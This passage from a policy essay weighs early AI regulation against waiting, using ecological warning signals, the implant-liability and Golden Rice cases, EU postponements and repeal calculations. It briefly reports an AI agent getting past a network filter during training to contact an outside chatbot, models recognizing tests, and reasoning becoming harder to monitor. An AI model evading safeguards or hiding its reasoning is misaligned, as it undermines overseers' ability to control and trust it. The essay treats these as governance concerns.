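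These delays concern what AI can do, or what it did on a particular day. Gradual disempowerment would produce no test score and no victim whose server could be inspected. The most relevant findings in the safety report are early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that people tend to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. Neither finding measures how much influence people have over a state or an economy. No one has estimated when good evidence about that influence will arrive, so the rate of learning about this threat is unknown.

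### Signs of growth and decline

The capacity to act depends on several things that can change in different directions, so it does not decline at a single speed. The law has probably grown stronger in Europe. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name. This was about five years after the first draft of the Act, and the EU has postponed some of companies' duties under it. Illinois has also passed a law on AI audits.

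The US Congress has considered stronger federal powers but has not yet created them. A House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

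A House proposal to limit state AI laws has since become more favorable to the states. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this change, but the revised bill's full text was not yet public. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

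A new power to block models might be useless against gradual disempowerment. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. A reliable system that slowly took over the work of a benefits office would meet none of the conditions for stopping a model. If such a bill also overrode some state laws, it could help the government prevent sudden catastrophes while weakening other possible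 responses to slow harm.

Public access to information has improved in some respects. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies across the industry. OpenAI also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information. OpenAI has also reported reduced monitorability, meaning that people can learn less about what its models are doing by reading their written reasoning. As a result, an investigator may obtain every record and still not understand why a system acted as it did.

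It is hard to say whether regulators' expertise is keeping up with AI. Bengio and colleagues think the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. Kolt and colleagues expect human checks to become inadequate in some areas because regulators would have to watch too many systems at once. They suggest regulators may need automated oversight despite its shortcomings. Automated oversight could make a regulator more effective in the short term, but also dependent on the technology it supervises. Counting expert staff would not reveal this dependence, because an agency could hire more people every year while fewer of them could check a model unaided.

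The technical means of controlling AI are weaker than those for older weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Russian missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equally objective test of whether an AI system will cause harm. Companies are improving their safeguards, but once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no later law can recall them all. In this respect, each such release permanently reduces what governments can do.

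Political leverage, by contrast, looked strong in late 2026. In one exit poll after the November midterm elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. These figures show that AI companies' plans can provoke an organized and successful response, although many voters may have been worried about electricity bills rather than disempowerment.

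Turning that concern into law will be harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. To protect their own committees' powers, some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

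Economic dependence on AI is probably growing, though adoption figures are a poor measure of it. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In a McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, and a company that earns little from its AI could presumably give it up easily. The relevant number is how many organizations could still do their work without AI, and neither source measures it.

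### Who has the power to pause?

AI companies stopped some of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models and later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

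These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop a training run quickly, but much weaker evidence about society's capacity to act, because each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule that judgement.

A company can also change its mind about when to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change matters most when several companies are closely matched, which is also when each would lose the most by pausing voluntarily. Anthropic paused some of its work six months later, which shows that it was still willing to be cautious, but not that it would accept a serious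 competitive loss.

The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September does not fill this gap. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could still give the public better information if the auditors published their findings, but companies can leave it, and it gives the public no power to stop them.

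To show that the public has this power, a government would have to stop something a company wanted to continue. The nearest example from 2026 is the Trump administration's restriction of advanced models, which left two of Anthropic's models unavailable for several weeks. So the US government can interrupt the supply of a model even without the new statutes Congress is debating. But other governments may have less influence over American companies.

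Even that example concerned new models, which few organizations depended on. To reverse gradual disempowerment, a government would have to withdraw AI from services already using it and find people to do the work. The 2026 pauses are almost no evidence of whether that is possible. A company can switch off a training run overnight, but it may have thousands of customers who could not manage without the model it sold them two years ago.

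### Is AI causing the decline?

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires a particular kind of decline, in which people lose influence because AI replaces them. A government can lose some of its capacity to act for many other reasons. The main signs of decline differ in how well they fit the argument:

| Sign of decline | Likely cause | Fit with the disempowerment argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Competition between companies | Poor |
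| The White House accord is voluntary, and the administration opposes state laws | Political choices | Poor, unless AI wealth influenced them |
| Models recognize tests, and their reasoning is harder to monitor | Features of newer models | Partial: AI is the cause, but not by replacing people |
| People who rely on AI tools may think less critically | Use of AI | Good, but the evidence is early and concerns individuals |
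| Young workers have fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI | Possibly AI | Good, but overall employment has not fallen |

The last sign has become somewhat clearer since the safety report, in which Bengio and colleagues found signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. In an August 2026 update, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. This could be an early stage of the loss of training that Kulveit and colleagues expect, though a weak market for junior staff is still far from a state that no longer needs its citizens.

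The political evidence, however, mostly suggests that AI companies are not already using their wealth to escape public control. If they were, they should be winning their main legislative battles, but the Senate voted almost unanimously against a ban on enforcing state AI laws. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. Colorado is a partial exception, because it replaced its AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

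Both sides can explain these results. Jedlička expects people to resist when AI threatens them, and the midterms look like an example. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that most voters still have jobs and pay taxes, so their influence should be intact for now. The results therefore count against the claim that disempowerment is already far advanced, but they are weak evidence about what would happen after AI had taken over much of the work. The relevant survival probability is the chance of keeping control then.

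AI can reduce people's capacity to act without any AI system seeking power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts the arrangements they rely on, even if no machine gains the control they lose. For example, a town could lose control of its bus service if it dismissed its planners and then found that its scheduling software could not cope with a flooded road. Someone who looked only for AI systems taking power would miss such cases.

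### Whether a warning would leave time to act

Ecologists have studied a similar question in lakes, which can change suddenly after years of gradual pressure. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) asked whether warning signs would come early enough for managers to prevent such a change. They modelled a fishery threatened either by overfishing from anglers or by people clearing trees to build houses along the shore. Trees that fall into the water give fish shelter and food, so the loss of shoreline trees gradually destroys their habitat.

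Statistical warning signs, such as greater swings in the measurements from the lake, became large only once the collapse had begun. Whether they were still useful depended on how quickly managers could reverse the cause. Managers could still save the fishery from overfishing by cutting the catch at once, but new trees grow too slowly to restore lost habitat in time. Carpenter told Devitt (2009), in *Study: Can nature's leading indicators presage environmental disaster?*, that the answer was "yes" if policy could change swiftly and "no" if there were delays.

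AI presents both kinds of problem. A dangerous training run resembles overfishing, because a company can stop it in a day, and the events of 2026 suggest that companies sometimes will. Lost skills resemble the trees. If a health service discovers that it has too few doctors who can read a scan without AI, it will need years to train more. A government could therefore reasonably wait for a warning before interrupting a model's development, but it should protect skills before one appears. Biggs and her co-authors found that there is often "a discrete window for policy action", as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) quotes her.

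In *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, Contamin and Ellison (2009) modeled how phosphorus turns a clear lake murky. Their model was based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, and the phosphorus could come from a factory pipe or from farmland. They let the lake change and then cut each source to zero. Closing the pipe let the lake recover fairly quickly. Recovery took much longer when farmers stopped adding phosphorus, because the soil kept releasing what it had stored over years. A ban on new uses of AI could be similarly slow to take effect, since it would leave existing dependence in place.

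They also calculated how much warning a manager would need. Even with a rapid and intensive response, an indicator had to give at least 20 years' notice to keep the risk of a sudden change below 5 per cent. The required notice grew exponentially with the response time. The 20-year figure comes from a model of one lake and does not apply directly to AI. The exponential growth is more worrying, because democratic governments respond slowly. If the same pattern held for AI, a government might gain more by cutting a year from its response time than by making its indicators slightly more sensitive.

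Random fluctuations made all six indicators that Contamin and Ellison tested less reliable. A good indicator must also avoid warning so early that managers pay for action they do not need.

Statistical warning signals have worked less well in real ecosystems than in models. A later study, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, distinguishes ecological changes that should produce the usual signals from those that should not. The signals measure how slowly a system recovers from small shocks, so they work only if an approaching change slows that recovery. People might lose influence to AI at a steady rate, without any such slowing. An analyst looking for larger and longer disturbances in society would then see nothing unusual.

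Marine fisheries offer more hope of a timely warning. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* concerns a more direct sign, a drop in a fish population's ability to replace itself. The equivalent for a profession would be a drop in the number of trainees. A hospital can see that no new radiologists are joining before it runs out of them. By this standard, the weak job market for young workers deserves attention now, even though it is too early to say what it means.

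### What to measure

Biggs and colleagues recommend that researchers work out critical levels at which managers should act, instead of only looking for change. For AI, this means deciding in advance how long a service may take to recover without AI, or how few trainees a profession can have, before the government must respond. Chin and colleagues help to identify what to measure. In their account, control requires people to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Any of these steps can fail, because indicators may lag behind events, officials may be unable to decide, or an intervention may come at the wrong time.

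The total response time is the sum of these steps. If a loss of skill becomes visible after 1 year, parliament takes 3 years to pass a law, and retraining takes 4 years, the response takes 8 years. If the service will pass the point of no return in 6 years, the government will be too late even if its indicator works perfectly. To succeed, it has to shorten the response by at least 2 years or start before the indicator changes.

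The following measures would cover each part of the capacity to act:

| Part of the capacity | What to measure each year | Sign of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Time from a public finding of harm to a binding order against an unwilling company | Orders come after the company has replaced the product |
| Information | Time from a serious failure to its disclosure | Delays grow, or outsiders find most of the failures |
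| Expertise | Trainees per retiring expert, and staff who can check a system unaided | Fewer than one trainee for each expert who retires |
| Technical means | Time needed to restore a service after officials switch off its AI | Recovery takes longer every year |
| Political leverage | How often laws follow majority opinion when AI companies oppose it | The majority loses more often |
| Economic dependence | Share of tax revenue that comes from people's work | The share falls as AI profits rise |

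None of these would show by itself that AI was the cause. Tax revenue from work might fall because the population was ageing, and trainees might avoid a profession because it paid badly. Researchers would need to compare services with and without AI, as in the trial of benefits offices described earlier. If only the heavy users of AI lost skills, that would be the first good evidence for the disempowerment argument on this point.

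The test of restoring a service without AI could also give a rough estimate of how fast capacity declines. Suppose a government tests 100 services that rely heavily on AI, and all of them can recover in time. A year later, 5 no longer can, so the yearly rate of loss is about 5 per cent. To justify waiting on the threat with a 10 per cent chance of being real, the rate of learning would have to be at least 22 per cent a year, which means good evidence would have to arrive within about four and a half years on average. Someone who wanted to wait could then be asked which study would be finished by then, and what result would change their mind.

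If 100 services passed every year while using more and more AI, supporters of waiting would have good evidence that this part of the capacity was surviving. They would still need to show that voters could force a government to use it. The new Congress is an early test, because a majority of voters told pollsters that AI and data centres mattered to their choice. If Congress passes binding rules over the objections of AI companies, and an agency then enforces one against a company that resists, political leverage will have survived its hardest test so far. If nothing passes, researchers will have to find out whether the cause was an ordinary dispute between a president and Congress or the growing influence of companies that need fewer people every year.

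## What acting too early costs and whether it can be undone

A government that restricts AI while it still can will probably turn out to have acted unnecessarily. If the threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real, nine out of ten such restrictions will prove premature. The earlier calculations used a cost of 20 for a restriction, without specifying what that cost includes or whether repeal would recover any of it.

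The most obvious harm from acting too early is that people get the benefits of a technology late or never. Rules may also fit the wrong problem, drive developers abroad, or strengthen regulators and the large companies that can afford to comply. And if the danger doesn't appear, people may ignore the next warning. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants state governments to show restraint, stresses the projects that never start, which are hard to count because nobody sees them. It cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 per cent within a few years, though it calls them very optimistic. Even at 2 per cent, a year's delay across the whole economy would be expensive, but keeping AI out of a few public services would sacrifice only a small part of that output.

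AI laws are too new for good measurements of these costs. Economists have measured some of them for medical implants and genetically modified crops.

### The lawsuits that frightened implant suppliers

Gans warns that the mere prospect of regulation could delay AI, and cites a 35 per cent fall in patents on medical implants under the threat of expanded liability. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, put the fall at 36 per cent and trace it to a wave of lawsuits, not to a new law. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. New cases involving DuPont rose from one in 1988 to 135 in 1994. Suppliers began refusing to sell materials to implant makers of every kind, because implants earned them too little to justify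 the risk.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had started the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, the average implant category produced about 0.98 patents a year instead of the 1.54 that Galasso and Luo would have expected. The gap was four times as large in 1995 as in 1990.

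The lawsuits had several of the effects that critics expect from premature regulation. They concerned particular implants but also reduced innovation in unrelated ones. Foreign firms suffered less than American ones because they could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. The six companies with the most patents also suffered less, perhaps because they could insure their suppliers against lawsuits. For four common types of device, including pacemakers and artificial hips, Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing inventions cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure doesn't fully account for injuries that patients avoided because fewer new devices reached the market.

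Correcting the problem took years. Bills to limit liability failed in Congress in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting then took another four or five years to recover. It never rose above its old path to make up for the lost years, so the missing inventions seem to have been lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo consider their evidence on the recovery only suggestive.

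In AI, too, a few large companies supply general-purpose models to many small firms, and nobody can predict the harm well. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. An AI company might refuse to supply models for medical advice if that use brought in little money and many lawsuits. But unlike DuPont, which could abandon implants, it could not abandon AI altogether.

The 36 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a clear rule would do, because the suppliers were reacting to unpredictable lawsuits, and a clear rule was the eventual remedy. If anything, the figure is evidence against relying on liability instead of regulation, as Bryan and Teodoridis would. It isn't typical of liability either, since two earlier studies found that greater liability generally went with more innovation, partly because firms looked for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and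 Innovation*, a later study of medical devices by Galasso and Luo, finds that lawsuits reduced new product launches in the affected categories but did not slow companies' patenting.

### Ten years without Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of this vitamin blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Breeders expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but no country had introduced them by 2012. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, used Arrow and Fisher's approach to calculate how much harm India's government would have had to fear to justify the delay.

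Let N be the value of introducing the rice at once if the fears are unfounded, which they put at $2.76 billion. There is an even chance, q, that the fears are unfounded. The answer arrives at a yearly rate, h, of 0.1, so it takes ten years on average, and the discount rate, μ, is about 3 per cent. A government that waits introduces the rice only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

qN × h/(μ + h) = ½ × 2.76 × 0.77 = $1.07 billion

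Introducing the rice immediately is worth $2.76 billion minus the feared harm. Waiting is better only if that harm exceeds about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years. The formula subtracts the full harm even though it has only a 50% chance of being real, so the $1.7 billion is best read as an average. On that reading, the harm if it occurred would have to exceed about $3.4 billion for waiting to be better.

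Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost 1.4 million years of healthy life and $707 million from a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice. They made pessimistic assumptions about the benefits and valued a year of healthy life at only $500. At $5,000, the loss would be about $7 billion. *The loss from underutilizing GM technologies*, which also uses real options, finds that the harm from Golden Rice would have to exceed between $2.7 billion and $29 billion, depending on the assumptions, to justify the delay. The estimates establish that the delay was costly, but their range is too wide to determine the size of the loss.

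Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002 and that other remedies existed. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that the 2002 date came from experienced breeders, and that regulation had slowed the work by making it very expensive to develop several varieties at once. They added that vitamin A deficiency remained common in South Asia despite the other remedies. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that regulation caused the whole delay. If it caused only five of the ten years, its cost falls to about $380 million.

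The approval rules also helped a large company. The humanitarian project behind the rice partnered with the agricultural company Syngenta, partly because Syngenta knew how to prepare the documents regulators required. Opponents then cited Syngenta's role as evidence that the rice was a public relations exercise for the industry.

The Golden Rice case applies best to uses of AI that have large, measurable benefits and are easy to withdraw, such as detecting cancer. It applies less well to gradual disempowerment. Opponents of Golden Rice feared it would harm health and the environment, but nobody thought that eating it would weaken India's ability to ban it. The calculation therefore assumes that the government will still be free to decide after it learns more about the risks.

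Its most useful lesson for AI may be how people can exploit the timing of evidence. Each dollar of feared harm counts as much in the decision as $1.63 of ordinary cost if the answer is ten years away, and as much as $1.97 if it is six months away. Opponents of a technology can therefore gain by raising new doubts just before a decision. AI companies could use the same tactic against a regulation by promising that much better evidence will arrive next year.

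### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit, education and policing. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's statement on the change, *Artificial Intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The postponement became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it and only six days before the original deadline, although the negotiators had given it the highest priority.

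The main official reason was that the EU was not ready. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and so was the designation of national authorities to enforce the rules. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs, according to Forkast, a trade publication. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to a Council of the EU negotiating text. The legislators had evidently set the date before they knew how long the preparations would take.

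Some of the rules also fitted badly. The new law exempts machinery from direct application of the Act and provides a way to limit the Act where rules on medical devices, toys or lifts already impose similar requirements.

The EU postponed the duties but did not repeal them. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". The article also mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

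Even the postponement is not fully reversible. A company that paid lawyers and engineers to meet the August deadline cannot get the money back. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also explains that the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate provision for systems that public authorities use. Sixteen more months of sales will therefore leave more systems outside the rules, possibly for good. A government that postpones a rule to reduce the cost of acting too early may lose some of its later control.

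### Rules that outlive their reasons

The EU had a deadline that forced it to decide. When a law has no deadline, legislators can keep it in place even if it no longer does any good. For example, the 1992 American law on home taping is mostly obsolete but is still law. Wesseler and Zilberman make a similar complaint about genetically modified crops, which have faced strict approval rules for years although extensive reviews found no harm to human health.

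They suggest that campaign groups keep the debate going because it brings in donations, but acknowledge that nobody has investigated this properly. An AI law might last too long for more ordinary reasons. Auditors and compliance staff would earn their living from it, and companies that had already paid to comply might be glad that new rivals had to do the same.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to consider the law again but doesn't determine what they decide. The 1994 US ban on certain assault weapons expired after ten years because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

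Some measures are easy to withdraw. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump repealed it within days of taking office in January 2025, although nobody had shown in the meantime that the dangers it addressed were unreal. Easy repeal therefore has a drawback, because a new government can end a necessary measure as quickly as an unnecessary one.

### How likely repeal has to be

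Suppose that the restriction's cost of 20 consists of 5 while society is learning whether the threat is real and 15 afterwards. As before, the threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real. If the government always repeals the restriction when it proves unnecessary, it pays the 15 only one time in ten, so the expected cost is

5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.5

If it never repeals the restriction, the cost is 20. In general, if r is the chance that it repeals an unnecessary restriction, the expected cost of acting early is

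20 − 0.9 × 15 × r = 20 − 13.5r

When the capacity to act has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, waiting costs 11.8. Acting early is cheaper if r is above 8.2/13.5, or about 61 per cent. The required chance of repeal changes quickly with the survival probability:

| Survival probability (s) | Expected cost of waiting | Acting early is better if the chance of repeal is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Waiting is better even if repeal is certain |
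| 0.95 | 6.9 | Above 97% |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | Above 61% |
| 0.85 | 16.7 | Above 24% |
| 0.8 | 21.6 | Acting early is better even without repeal |

If unnecessary rules were certain to be repealed, the break-even survival probability would rise from 0.82 to about 0.95. A government that trusted itself to repeal them could therefore justify acting early even if it was fairly confident of keeping its capacity to act.

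The result also depends on how likely the threat is. If its probability is 5 per cent and s is 0.9, acting early is better only if the chance of repeal is at least about 99 per cent. If its probability is 1 per cent, the loss is at least 5.15 from acting early and 1.18 from waiting, so waiting is better even if repeal is certain. Someone who thinks the threat is that unlikely can therefore reasonably oppose a restriction even if they accept that it would be temporary.

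Repeal may also come too late to avoid the whole later cost of 15. Implant patenting took years to recover after Congress acted, and an AI company that has moved abroad may not return. Acting early is therefore better only if the chance of repeal, multiplied by the share of the later cost that repeal would avoid, exceeds the 61 per cent threshold. If each is 80 per cent, the product is 64 per cent and acting early is barely better. If repeal would avoid only half of the later cost, waiting is better even when repeal is certain.

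Mistaken repeal is a greater danger. Suppose the government sometimes repeals the restriction even though the threat is real, and cannot then reinstate it. Each percentage point of the risk of this mistake adds almost 1 to the expected cost, because society saves 15 but loses 1,000. Even if the government always repealed unnecessary restrictions, a 5.4 per cent chance of repealing a necessary one would eliminate the advantage of acting early.

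A sunset clause can make both unnecessary and necessary restrictions more likely to end. Suppose that without one, the government would repeal an unnecessary restriction 40 per cent of the time and never repeal a necessary one, so that acting early costs 14.6. If the clause raises the chance of ending an unnecessary restriction to 80 per cent but also lets a necessary one lapse 5 per cent of the time, the cost falls only to 14.1. The clause is much more useful if somebody can tell whether the restriction is necessary. Legislators could, for example, require an independent body to report on the evidence a year before the law expires, and extend the law automatically if the report is late.

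The actual cases are too few and too varied to show whether a 61 per cent chance of repeal is realistic. One executive order ended within days of a change of president, while suppliers of implant materials waited eight years for relief. The legal form of a measure may matter as much as its content, since a regulator can end a temporary ban more easily than a parliament can abolish a licensing system that many jobs depend on.

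### Does early action build capacity or use it up?

A government that regulates early has to hire people and learn how to enforce its rules. The EU is the best example. Even while it postponed the high-risk duties, it gave its AI Office stronger powers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists powers to open investigations, demand information, carry out inspections and impose repeated fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover. The Council also argues in its negotiating text that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can guide the rest. A government that had only studied AI would not have this experience.

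But a law doesn't create capacity by itself. Less than two months before the original deadline, two thirds of the member states had not fully designated their authorities. The postponement also gave them an extra year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for testing AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The EU therefore delayed some of its own learning as well as the companies' duties.

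Early action can also provoke a reaction that leaves a government with less power. After the implant lawsuits, Congress removed most patients' right to sue the suppliers, who invoked the exemption in five cases over the next 18 years and won them all. Before Colorado weakened its AI law, the governor and dozens of small companies had worried that it would deter a valuable industry. President Trump repealed his predecessor's order, and his administration told federal agencies to use AI more quickly. That may owe more to the change of president than to a backlash against the order.

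The evidence on credibility is mixed too. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the companies refused. The companies carried on. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies still asked for the means to slow progress later. This is weak evidence, because the 2023 letter imposed no costs on anyone. A ban that closed businesses and then proved pointless might damage its supporters' reputation much more. But Wesseler and Zilberman complain that stories about genetically modified cotton killing sheep and driving farmers to suicide remained influential in India despite being incorrect. If they are right, false alarms do not always discredit the people who raise them.

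These effects could easily change whether acting early is worthwhile. Suppose society will later face a second threat of the same size and probability, with a 90 per cent chance of keeping its capacity to deal with it. If a backlash against the first restriction reduces that chance to 80 per cent, the government will have to restrict at once next time, at a cost of 20 instead of 11.8. This adds 8.2 to the cost of acting early now. Acting early would then cost 14.7, compared with 11.8 for waiting, even if the government were certain to repeal the restriction when it was unnecessary.

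If experience with the first restriction instead raises the chance to 100 per cent, the second threat will cost 2, a saving of 9.8. Even a restriction that the government never repeals would then cost 10.2, less than waiting. A change of ten percentage points in later capacity can therefore matter more than whether the government repeals the first restriction.

Governments have some influence over whether acting early builds capacity. A narrow rule that comes with money for inspectors is more likely to build it than a broad rule that begins before anyone can enforce it. How a government justifies the rule also matters. A minister who says that AI will certainly disempower people will look foolish if nothing happens. The minister could instead say that there is a one in ten chance, and that the rule will end if a named study finds no harm, so that the public knows in advance that the danger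 will probably not appear.
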